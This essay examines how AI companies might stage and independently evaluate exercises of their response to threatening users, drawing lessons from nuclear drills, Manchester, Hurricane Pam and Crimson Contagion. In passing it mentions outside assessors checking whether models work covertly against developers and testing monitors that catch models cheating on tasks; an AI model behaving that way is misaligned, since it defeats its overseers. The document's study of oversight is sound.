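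The weak point of these exercises is that they involve little surprise. Everyone normally knows the date, and participants agree beforehand on what they will do. The operator usually writes the accident scenario and sends it to the NRC at least 60 days ahead. This leaves the industry with much of the power to choose the scenario, although the federal government scores the exercise.

The NRC eventually decided that the scenarios had become predictable to responders, because they usually built up step by step to a large release of radiation. In 2011 it required operators to vary them, for example with an attack on the plant or an accident that releases little or no radiation. Similarly, if every exercise at an AI company ended in a call to the police, its reviewers would learn to expect one.

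### Mock attacks on the same plants

The NRC also tests whether a plant's guards can stop an armed attack. In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers with laser weapons try to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. A 2005 law requires these exercises at least every three years. NRC inspectors judge the result. If they find a serious weakness, the operator has to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

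Operators get advance notice because the plant needs two sets of guards, one to take part in the exercise and another to protect the site from real attackers during it.

In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found serious problems with the earlier version of the program. Plants had faced the mock attacks with extra guards or barriers, so they could pass with defences they didn't normally have. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and the weapons were unrealistic.

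The NRC then moved to a better-trained attacking force, but the GAO warned in 2004 about a conflict of interest. The industry had chosen the security company Wackenhut, which supplied the guards at about half the plants, to manage the attackers. Wackenhut would sometimes be testing its own employees, and it could lose a customer if an attack was convincing. The 2005 law required the NRC to reduce such conflicts.

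Even two participants who see the scenario in advance can spoil a test. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in 2004 that two members of the guard force at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 exercise. The guards did better than the simulations had predicted, and the inspector general considered the results unreliable.

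In an AI company's exercise, whoever plays the dangerous user is the equivalent of the attacking force. If the company hired its moderation contractor for this role, the contractor would have a reason to make the user easy to spot. An outside evaluator wouldn't fix this, because she could score the response accurately and the test would still be easy.

### Canada's review of OpenAI

The outside review closest to misuse response began after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to assess OpenAI's new safety protocols (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He also wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI wouldn't comment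 on that request, but Solomon said its chief executive had told him such reassessments were already under way.

The two requests differ in who does the scoring. OpenAI would recheck its own decisions, while the institute would judge the protocols from outside.

By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, Solomon said at a party convention. He promised that "we will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). As of early December, the institute does not appear to have published one.

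The institute may have advised the minister in private, which would help him but no one else. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could ask for redactions, or whether the institute looked at how staff handled any actual cases. Access to protocols shows an evaluator only the rules. An evaluator who read that managers must call the responsible police force, for example, would not learn that finding the number takes 15 minutes.

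The government also has little power to require fixes. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour. If the institute found OpenAI's criteria too narrow, the minister would have to rely on persuasion or a new law. Solomon was already promising an online harms bill in April but did not say directly whether it would cover chatbots.

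### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators at Anthropic have much deeper access, but to a different subject. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now has staff at the company with "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

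METR's first report under this kind of access was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. The assessment didn't cover how Anthropic handles dangerous users.

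A company without a veto over a report can still withhold much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

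METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they still have to take on trust.

Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture could come closer to testing misuse response. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards among the firm's tasks, which might include testing the classifiers that detect misuse. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to assess how a company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with that job could reasonably ask to watch a staged case go through the review queue.

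Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in keeping AI companies as partners. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The criteria also cover financial and operational dependence. Anthropic admits that the industry has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. FEMA's fees are one way to separate paying for an evaluator from choosing one.

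### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get similar access to OpenAI. That month the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and one of the principles gives it time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

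None of their announced projects tests how OpenAI responds to dangerous users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's statement that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

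METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitors. The method resembles that of a misuse exercise, since testers check whether software detects something dangerous. But METR is testing for misbehaviour by models, and a monitor that catches a model cheating on a task may be no use for detecting a man who is threatening his former manager.

The terms of these projects are still worth studying because a company might offer similar ones for an exercise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may see it before publication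 and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction would matter little in a misuse exercise, which would normally involve models the public uses.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to it. A similar arrangement could be valuable in a misuse exercise, because the exercise might show executives overruling the safety team, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege they did. A committee outside management would be better placed to receive that finding.

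Apollo's terms would cause more difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. On day 9, the evaluator learned about the slow search for a phone number by asking the duty manager. Under Apollo's terms, she would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the manager's browser history, before she could publish the most useful finding about the referral stage. But Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

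NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

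In an exercise, being able to interview only people on an approved list would be a bigger problem for the evaluator than lacking access to Slack. The players would include whichever reviewers were on shift, and the one who dismissed the case might not be on the list. Access to Slack matters too, because colleagues may discuss a difficult case there without recording anything in the official log.

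The table sets the arrangements side by side. "None announced" means that the organisations have not described such a power in public.

| Arrangement | Subject or scenario | Access | Scoring | Publication | Requiring fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise under HSEEP | Host and its planning team | Host decides | Evaluators whom the host picks | Host decides | Host's own improvement plan |
| Emergency exercise near a nuclear plant | Accident, usually written by the operator | Federal evaluators attend | FEMA and the NRC | FEMA's findings are public | The NRC can ultimately shut the reactor |
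| Mock attack on a nuclear plant | Attack, under NRC oversight | NRC inspectors attend | NRC | Public totals, secret details | NRC |
| Canadian review of OpenAI | Safety protocols, including referrals | OpenAI's protocols | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Apparently no report yet | None announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Speed of AI research | "Employee-like" | METR | Anthropic can redact | None announced |
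| OpenAI's assessors | Behaviour of models and safeguards against it | OpenAI decides, case by case | Each assessor | OpenAI can request redactions and time for fixes | None announced |

### What insiders see and outsiders notice

There are good reasons for insiders to run an exercise themselves. They know that support reports and the software's flags go into different queues, and they can write a scenario that crosses from one to the other. An outsider might need weeks to discover that there are two queues. Insiders can also fix a dangerous fault the same evening they find it.

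They may already have permission to read users' conversations too, and giving more people that permission reduces users' privacy. This argument is strong for a review of old cases, like the one Solomon requested, but much weaker for an exercise, because the man, his sister and the novelist don't exist. An outsider can read all of a staged case without intruding on anyone, as long as the company keeps real users' chats off the screen.

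Insiders have trouble noticing what everyone around them takes for granted. A reviewer who has always worked through the queue in order may see nothing odd in a 95-minute wait, while someone from an ambulance service would ask at once why the most urgent case wasn't first. Employees may also hesitate to give the worst rating to a rule that their vice-president wrote.

Outsiders can also have divided loyalties. A nonprofit that mainly studies one company's models depends on that company for access, even if it takes no money from it. Retired police officers may think that more referrals are always better, and a privacy lawyer may think the opposite, so it would be sensible to invite both.

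The first power a company should give up is probably choosing the scenario, because otherwise it could too easily avoid a known weakness. Suppose staff can think of ten plausible threats and the system would fail on three of them. If the company chose two threats to test, it could easily pick two of the seven that the system handles well. If an outsider drew two at random, the chance of hitting at least one failure would be 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 53%. Drawing three would raise the chance to about 71%.

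### A mixed team and a public summary

A team of insiders and outsiders could divide the work. This is a proposal and does not describe any company's practice. Staff who know the system would write a long list of possible plots, and outside members could add their own. An outside lead would choose from the list and tell only the few controllers who have to prepare the exercise, to reduce the risk of a leak like the one at Y-12. European banks already combine a small internal control team with external testers.

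Someone with no business ties to the company should play the man in the staged case. Evaluators would receive all records of that case, including staff messages about it, and could speak to any player afterwards. For real cases, they would see only aggregate figures such as the median wait. Two evaluators would rate each important decision, one from inside the company and one from outside.

The company needs to keep some details secret. If it published the man's messages, it couldn't use them again, and a real attacker might learn which account detail gave him away. But most of what the public needs to know isn't sensitive. For day 9, a summary could say:

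> Staff missed both targets. The simulated police had the facts after 167 minutes instead of 135, mainly because an urgent report waited behind older cases. Staff also wrongly referred one of the two harmless users.

The full report would go to a board committee and, where one exists, a regulator. The US handles the results of mock attacks on nuclear plants in a similar way. The 2005 law requires the NRC to report them to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions, and the public version gives totals without revealing particular plants' weak points. Those totals reassure people about the industry as a whole, but residents can't use them to find out whether their local plant failed. A summary that combined several AI companies' results would have the same disadvantage.

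Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement. Writing about the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards unless outsiders see the evidence, and that companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Such claims are easier to make about misuse response. For example, a reader who sees the stage times can check the claim "within 135 minutes" without knowing any secrets. Cotra's objection would be justified if an evaluator instead offered the opinion that the company has a "mature process".

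A company can reasonably ask for time to repair a fault before announcing it, since an attacker might exploit a queue that nobody watches at weekends. But without a deadline, it could postpone the report by never finishing the repair. Ninety days would be enough for most changes to queues and contact lists. After that, the evaluators could publish anyway, leaving out only the detail that would help an attacker. They should also have METR's right to say what the company removed and whether the removal affected their conclusions.

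### What the law requires

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require related work, but none appears to require a company to exercise its whole misuse response system.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds independent external evaluation in many cases. The code focuses on large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer could test its models thoroughly for these risks without ever checking whether a reviewer can reach the police in a small town.

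The Digital Services Act is more relevant to individual threats. It obliges hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty applies less clearly to a private conversation with a chatbot than to a public post. The strictest tier, which ChatGPT must comply with by January 2027, also requires a company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous 12 months, and the company must either follow their recommendations or explain why not. The law gives outsiders some influence over access, scoring and fixes. It doesn't require a staged threat, but an auditor could ask for one to check whether a safeguard works in practice.

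The same law comes closest to providing for exercises in its article on crisis protocols, which lets the European Commission encourage large platforms to help write and test plans for extraordinary threats to public security or health. Participation is voluntary, and the plans would cover events like a pandemic or a terrorist attack, not one user's messages.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. They must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a model escaping control and causing injury, so a user's threat against his manager would normally fall outside it. Companies may redact their published documents to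 protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like California's law, it is mainly about catastrophic harm.

In California, AI companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Its staff already know how to plan and evaluate exercises. The law requires the office to collect the reports but not to test anyone.

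## Do findings lead to fixes, and do fixes improve real responses?

On day 9 of the invented scenario, the sister's photograph spent 95 minutes in the review queue, and the simulated police got the facts 32 minutes late. Recording these delays makes the next person under threat safer only if someone then changes the queue and checks that the change works on a busy Saturday evening.

### From a late call to its cause

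In HSEEP, DHS, FEMA's parent department, describes root cause analysis as a search for the most basic reason why people did not act as expected. Evaluators ask why something happened, then ask why again about the answer. For day 9, the chain might look like this:

1. The police got the facts late, mainly because the photograph waited behind 31 older cases.
2. It waited there because the software puts support-desk reports last.
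3. The software puts them last because the support form contains nothing to rank them by.
4. The form lacks this because the company designed it for billing complaints, and nobody is responsible for the link between the support desk and the review team.

The logs and the queue settings would reveal the first two answers. Evaluators would have to get the other two from engineers and managers.

The evaluators can reasonably stop asking why when they reach a cause that the company can remove and that would otherwise produce the same delay again. If they had stopped at the first answer and the company had added a third reviewer, the 31 cases would have taken about 62 minutes and the whole response about 134, one minute under the target. The company might then have considered the problem solved. But if 200 cases were waiting, as in the surge variation, three reviewers would need six hours and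 40 minutes to reach the photograph.

### A fix with an owner and a deadline

The evaluators' findings go into the after-action report, and the corrective actions go into the improvement plan. Participants discuss drafts of both at a meeting, where they can correct the evaluators and agree on who will do what by when. In its 2007 manual, DHS recommended holding this meeting within a month of the exercise.

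For corrective actions, that manual also recommends wording such as "Train the 24-hour warning point staff on reading siren system printouts" over "Train on the alert and warning process", because the longer version states who needs to learn what.

The example in the current manual is less convincing. In it, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what in a chemical spill. The city has 90 days to finish planning the seminar but 105 days to identify the people it needs to invite, so it would plan the event before knowing who was coming. The action includes no date for the seminar itself and no way to tell whether it reduced the confusion.

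For the queue, an AI company could write:

> Within 30 days, the head of review software will change the queue so that support reports of threats to a named person go to the front. Until then, support staff will phone the duty reviewer about these reports. The action is complete when reviewers have opened each of 20 staged reports within ten minutes, on evenings with at least 30 older cases waiting.

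The phone calls give people some protection during those 30 days. The company's old policy prohibited support agents from phoning reviewers, so managers would have to change that rule immediately. Twenty attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, but they are much better evidence than an engineer's note that the work is done.

The older manual assigns each corrective action to an "action officer", who is responsible for completing it and regularly reports progress. The organisers then circulate a list of missed benchmarks. However, for a complex problem, the manual accepts a plan that includes only the first steps, such as setting up a working group. A company could complete that step on time without changing the queue.

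### How a fix can cause new trouble

The company could respond to day 9 in several ways. The table lists proposals for the invented company.

| What changes | Possible fix | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A model scores the text and photographs in support reports for urgency | It scores a page of the novelist's thriller as highly as the man's note |
| Rule | Support staff must phone a reviewer about any threat that names a person and a time | They forget, or they phone about everything |
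| Staffing | A third reviewer works on Saturday evenings | The delay returns on a busier evening |
| Software | Reports of threats to a named person go to the front of the queue | So many reports go to the front that they wait for each other |
| Outside contact | A manager checks the police contact list every month | The number works, but the officer who answers has no idea what to do with the report |

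The company needs different ways to check these fixes. A few staged reports would show whether the software now puts them at the front of the queue, but testing a classifier takes hundreds of threats and harmless messages that resemble them. A new rule needs checking again after several months, when staff have had time to forget it. The contact list would save the 15 minutes the duty manager spent looking for a number, but it wouldn't affect the queue.

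A successful fix can also move the delay somewhere else. Suppose a specialist needs 15 minutes per case, as on day 9, and so can handle four an hour. The improved form makes threats easier to report, so support staff send more of them, and reviewers now escalate six cases an hour instead of three. After three hours, six cases are waiting for the specialist, and the next one will wait 90 minutes. The photograph would reach a reviewer quickly, but the wait for the specialist would cancel out nearly all the time saved.

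Fixes to a classifier often increase false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are real threats, and the current cutoff catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless conversations. A lower cutoff catches 90 but wrongly flags 2%. The company catches ten more threats but also flags 999 more harmless conversations, which would take about 100 hours to review at six minutes each. Without more reviewers, the extra false alarms will lengthen the review queue for all flagged conversations, including the ten additional threats. A retest therefore has to time the whole response and count false alarms, even if the company changed only one step.

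### An old scenario and an unseen one

A retest on a quiet evening could succeed even if nobody had changed anything. With only five older cases in the queue, two reviewers would reach the photograph within about 15 minutes. To find out whether the company has fixed the fault, controllers need to repeat the original scenario with about 31 cases waiting.

But staff may remember the sister's photograph, and engineers may have built a fix that works for little else. The retest therefore also needs a scenario that none of them has seen, in which a threat goes through the same handoff in a different way, such as a teacher phoning the support desk to read out a former pupil's threat. If reviewers opened the photograph within five minutes but left the teacher's report for an hour, the company would have fixed only one example of the handoff problem.

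The unseen scenario should include a new harmless lookalike, such as a screenplay page that a worried brother sends in, to check that staff aren't treating every report as urgent.

A fix can also stop working when the company changes something else. These are suggested triggers for a new test.

| Change | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|
| New classifier, cutoff or underlying model | Run the saved threats and lookalikes through the software |
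| Different information attached to each case | Give flagged cases to reviewers who haven't seen them before |
| New queue order, shift pattern or review contractor | Send a staged urgent report on a busy evening |
| New referral criteria, or a new person who approves referrals | Discuss borderline cases around a table, then drill the day 9 decision |
| New feature, such as voice or memory between chats | Write a multi-turn scenario that uses it |
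| New country or language | Drill the search for the right police force, with messages by a native speaker |

New safety features could also leave reviewers with less information than they had in earlier exercises. If ChatGPT automatically ends chats in which someone fixates on violence, as OpenAI has announced, a user may never write the later message that names the target.

### Confidence is easier to measure than performance

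Evidence on whether exercises improve real responses comes mostly from health care. The Kirkpatrick model, a common way to judge training, separates four possible effects: participants' reactions, their learning, changes in their behaviour, and the effect of those changes on results. Researchers have measured the first two far more often than the last.

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies. Just after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. For organisations, the most commonly reported benefits were finding gaps in plans and having a chance to share lessons. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real emergency, so the review couldn't establish whether the improvements lasted or led to better responses.

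The evidence on large exercises is also thin. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* searched for studies published worldwide between 2001 and 2021 and included only 20. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, assessed 31 studies and noted that little systematic work had examined whether such exercises build the skills responders need.

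Ghanawi, in *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness*, summarises a more positive review of 29 articles, which called exercises an excellent tool but recommended more rigorous evaluation. According to the summary, exercises improve emergency plans by identifying their weaknesses. By that standard, the day 9 exercise would have succeeded once it identified a weakness, even before anyone changed the queue.

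Two other papers do not show whether exercises improve real responses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) looked for practices that could improve exercises, not for proof that agencies with more exercises handle outbreaks better. *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners’ emergency response learning?* measured how much staff thought they had learned and how confident they felt. Confidence is useful in an emergency, but confident staff can still rely on wrong information, such as an outdated phone number.

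A good score in an exercise does not prove that a real response will be good. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) found little research on how data from simulated emergencies support the conclusions people draw from them.

Disasters are rare and researchers can't schedule them, which explains much of this gap. An AI company could run a better study because it handles urgent reports regularly. It could randomly choose half of its review teams to do an exercise first, then compare how quickly each half handles real urgent reports over the next three months. If it changed the queue for everyone at once, any difference between the halves would come from the practice, not the software. It still couldn't measure how many attacks the exercise prevented, because attacks are too rare.

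### Manchester's hospitals and police

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. That March, the region's health services had held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a real-time exercise called Socrates, which simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare people who had recently practised with people who hadn't.

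*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise differed clearly from the others on only one of 18 measures of the response, how effective they considered their own training (an average of 3.61, compared with 3.06 for the others). The two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 for those who had practised and 3.94 for the others.

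The difference in training is unlikely to be luck, because even with 18 comparisons, the chance of at least one result that strong would be less than 2% if the groups were the same. But all these measures are people's own opinions. The survey didn't compare how quickly patients received treatment or how many survived, so it is hard to agree with Skryabina and colleagues that the study provides "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. However, some people who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who knew what to do, which could have hidden a real benefit.

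The interviews are better evidence for the exercises. Staff had found basic problems with supplying blood and fixed them before the attack. Socrates had also tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. One participant said officials would not have used the plan that night without confidence in those results. Because they used it, ambulance controllers didn't have to phone around for beds. Another participant had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this saved lives.

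Exercising plausibly helped here, because staff could describe what they had learned, what they had changed and how they used it. The short gap between the exercise and the real response probably helped too. One participant wasn't sure the response would have gone as smoothly six months after the exercise.

In May 2016, a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, police rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping centre. The Force Duty Officer, the inspector who takes charge at the start of a major incident, was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. The police did not act on this warning. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry, called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan better. The Jersey Evening Post also reports that an outside inspector warned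 an assistant chief constable about the same risk in 2016.

On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was struggling within 26 minutes to manage his different roles, and people had difficulty reaching him by phone. He told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but Saunders disagreed. Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on earlier exercises, when doing so could have reduced the burden on him. The force had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack.

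The kind of fix may explain part of the difference. One hospital participant described the blood supply problems as "very basic, easy to fix niggles". Reducing the duty officer's workload meant giving some of his tasks to other people, and perhaps hiring people to do them.

Some of the later fixes changed equipment and working arrangements, so they rely less on people's memory. According to Professional Security, emergency services now share a radio channel, and a liaison officer sits with the duty officer during working hours. At other times, the two communicate over a dedicated phone line. The bomb exploded at 10:31 pm, so if a similar attack happened at that hour, the duty officer would again depend on the phone, though on a better line. Evaluators should retest the arrangement late in the evening.

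### Hurricane Pam

Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,800 people in 2005. About a year earlier, officials had rehearsed for a major hurricane striking New Orleans, using a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. The exercise was supposed to produce a plan for a disaster too large for state and local agencies to handle alone.

Officials had been seeking federal support for such a plan since 1999. Senator Susan Collins, whose committee investigated the response to Katrina, complained that "delay followed delay" and that FEMA then cut the funding, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). The states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but the reduced exercise had a weaker storm and no evacuation. A follow-up session was postponed to July 2005, a month before Katrina, and Collins said nobody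 had produced any further planning documents by the time the hurricane hit.

A Senate committee held a hearing on Pam to examine the lessons that "with such terrible consequences went unlearned" (*Senate Hearing 109-403*). According to PBS (2006), a House report also found that officials had not completely implemented Pam's lessons. PBS adds that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were hurricane drills. The House committee on Katrina said more broadly that officials had "somehow not implemented" lessons they thought they had learned (quoted in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Here's what we need to do to prevent another pandemic*, 2021).

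State and local officials partly disagreed, arguing that they had used ideas from Pam and that those ideas had reduced the damage. Pam therefore looks more like a plan that officials never finished than a finished plan they ignored. No one can know how many lives a complete plan would have saved.

The cuts also limited what people could learn from the exercise. Without an evacuation, it could show little about how one would go wrong. An AI company would have the same problem if it dropped the weekend police call from its scenario to save money.

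### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part in Crimson Contagion, a four-day functional exercise about a new influenza pandemic. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. It also lacked the money for a response on that scale. The country couldn't make enough masks, vaccines or syringes, and states didn't know which federal office to ask for supplies.

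Other problems were much simpler. Some state press officers never received the details for joining a conference call because federal officials didn't have their contact information.

COVID-19 arrived within months of the exercise. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had taken little action on many of the lessons.

The timing weakens this as an example of neglect. The message at the front of the after-action report is dated 9 December 2019, nearly four months after the exercise, and the cover is dated January 2020. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in that time, and the department would have needed more money from Congress. But federal officials could have collected the missing contact details in a few days. They could also have told states where to send requests, even if a new computer system would have taken longer.

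In part, Crimson Contagion confirmed larger problems that officials already suspected. The department had created the exercise series because its responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country needed to prepare better for emergencies that FEMA does not lead.

The table of contents lists no improvement plan, though the department may have kept one separately. One recommendation is that the department "should consider publishing a strategy" for deciding on states' requests. It names an office but no person or deadline, so it would be hard to tell whether the work was late.

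### Why the same lessons come back

A 2012 review found the same kinds of problems in many after-action reports from real incidents, according to ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health preparedness. Such repetition suggests that organisations often identify a lesson without changing anything.

In their Manchester paper, Skryabina and colleagues draw on a distinction between single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects the process that failed, and double-loop learning, in which it also questions the policies and assumptions behind that process. Organisations often miss the chance for double-loop learning because the deeper causes are hard to identify and managers don't follow them up.

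After day 9, a company using single-loop learning would move reports of threats to the front of the queue. With double-loop learning, it would also ask why it treats a warning from a relative as customer service. It might then find the same fault elsewhere, such as in the press office, where a journalist's warning about a user could sit in a general inbox all weekend.

Fixes also depend on money and authority. The director of a review team can change the order of its queue, but may have no power over the support desk's software or the legal department's rules. If the improvement plan assigns all three problems to that director, the last two may well reappear in the next exercise. The Manchester inquiry also found that some emergency services had no system to ensure their staff learned from exercises, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

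### Can an exercise become a display?

A sceptic could argue that exercises mainly reassure people. A company could run one, announce that it had tested its safeguards, and leave the difficult problems it found unfixed. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that tabletop exercises are effective only if organisations carry out the recommendations. An exercise that leads to no fixes could do harm, because a minister might accept it in place of improvements, or the company might cite it in court as proof that it took care.

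Official language can encourage this impression. Robert Kadlec, the official who directed Crimson Contagion, wrote in the introduction to the report that the exercise showed "a national commitment to excellence that will translate into lives saved". But the report also frankly described his own department's lack of money and authority, and he urged participants to turn solutions into written policies.

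The number of exercises is therefore a poor measure of readiness. More than 100 exercises did not lead Manchester's police to reduce the duty officer's workload, although at least one had shown that it was too heavy. The usual remedies are public tracking, deadlines, outside verification and consequences for inaction, but the cases suggest that each can fail when used alone.

Public tracking would let outsiders see which problems remain. The Crimson Contagion report was restricted to people who needed to know its contents, and the department released it only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. An AI company could publish a short description of each finding, its deadline and whether the fix has passed a retest. An attacker would learn very little from an entry such as "Urgent reports can wait too long, 40 days overdue". A similar list from OpenAI would show which of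 the changes it promised after Tumbler Ridge are complete. But a company could make its list look good by choosing actions like Central City's seminar, which it can complete without solving the problem. The list should therefore mark a fix as finished only after it passes a retest.

Deadlines do little if the people responsible lack the means to meet them. Pam's follow-up session was scheduled but still delayed. When money isn't immediately available, the older DHS manual recommends both a short-term and a long-term solution. The phone call between the support desk and the reviewer is a short-term solution that the company could introduce the same evening.

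Outside verification might catch a company that declares a fault fixed before it is. In Manchester, however, an outsider identified the duty officer's problem and told a senior officer, and the force still did too little. An AI company's evaluators would need the right to return after the deadline, stage an urgent report on a busy evening and publish the result.

Penalties give managers a stronger reason to act, but they can also encourage easy exercises. If executives lost their bonuses whenever an exercise went badly, they would prefer exercises with obvious threats, held when staff weren't busy. Penalizing overdue fixes would be better. The four-month limit for fixing problems in emergency preparedness around American nuclear plants works roughly this way.

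The company could send any serious finding that is still open after 90 days to a board committee, since shutting down a chatbot over a slow review queue would be out of proportion. The directors would have to pay for the fix, suspend the feature involved or accept the risk in writing. For the slow queue, accepting the risk would mean signing a statement that a warning about a planned killing may wait an hour and a half on a Saturday evening.
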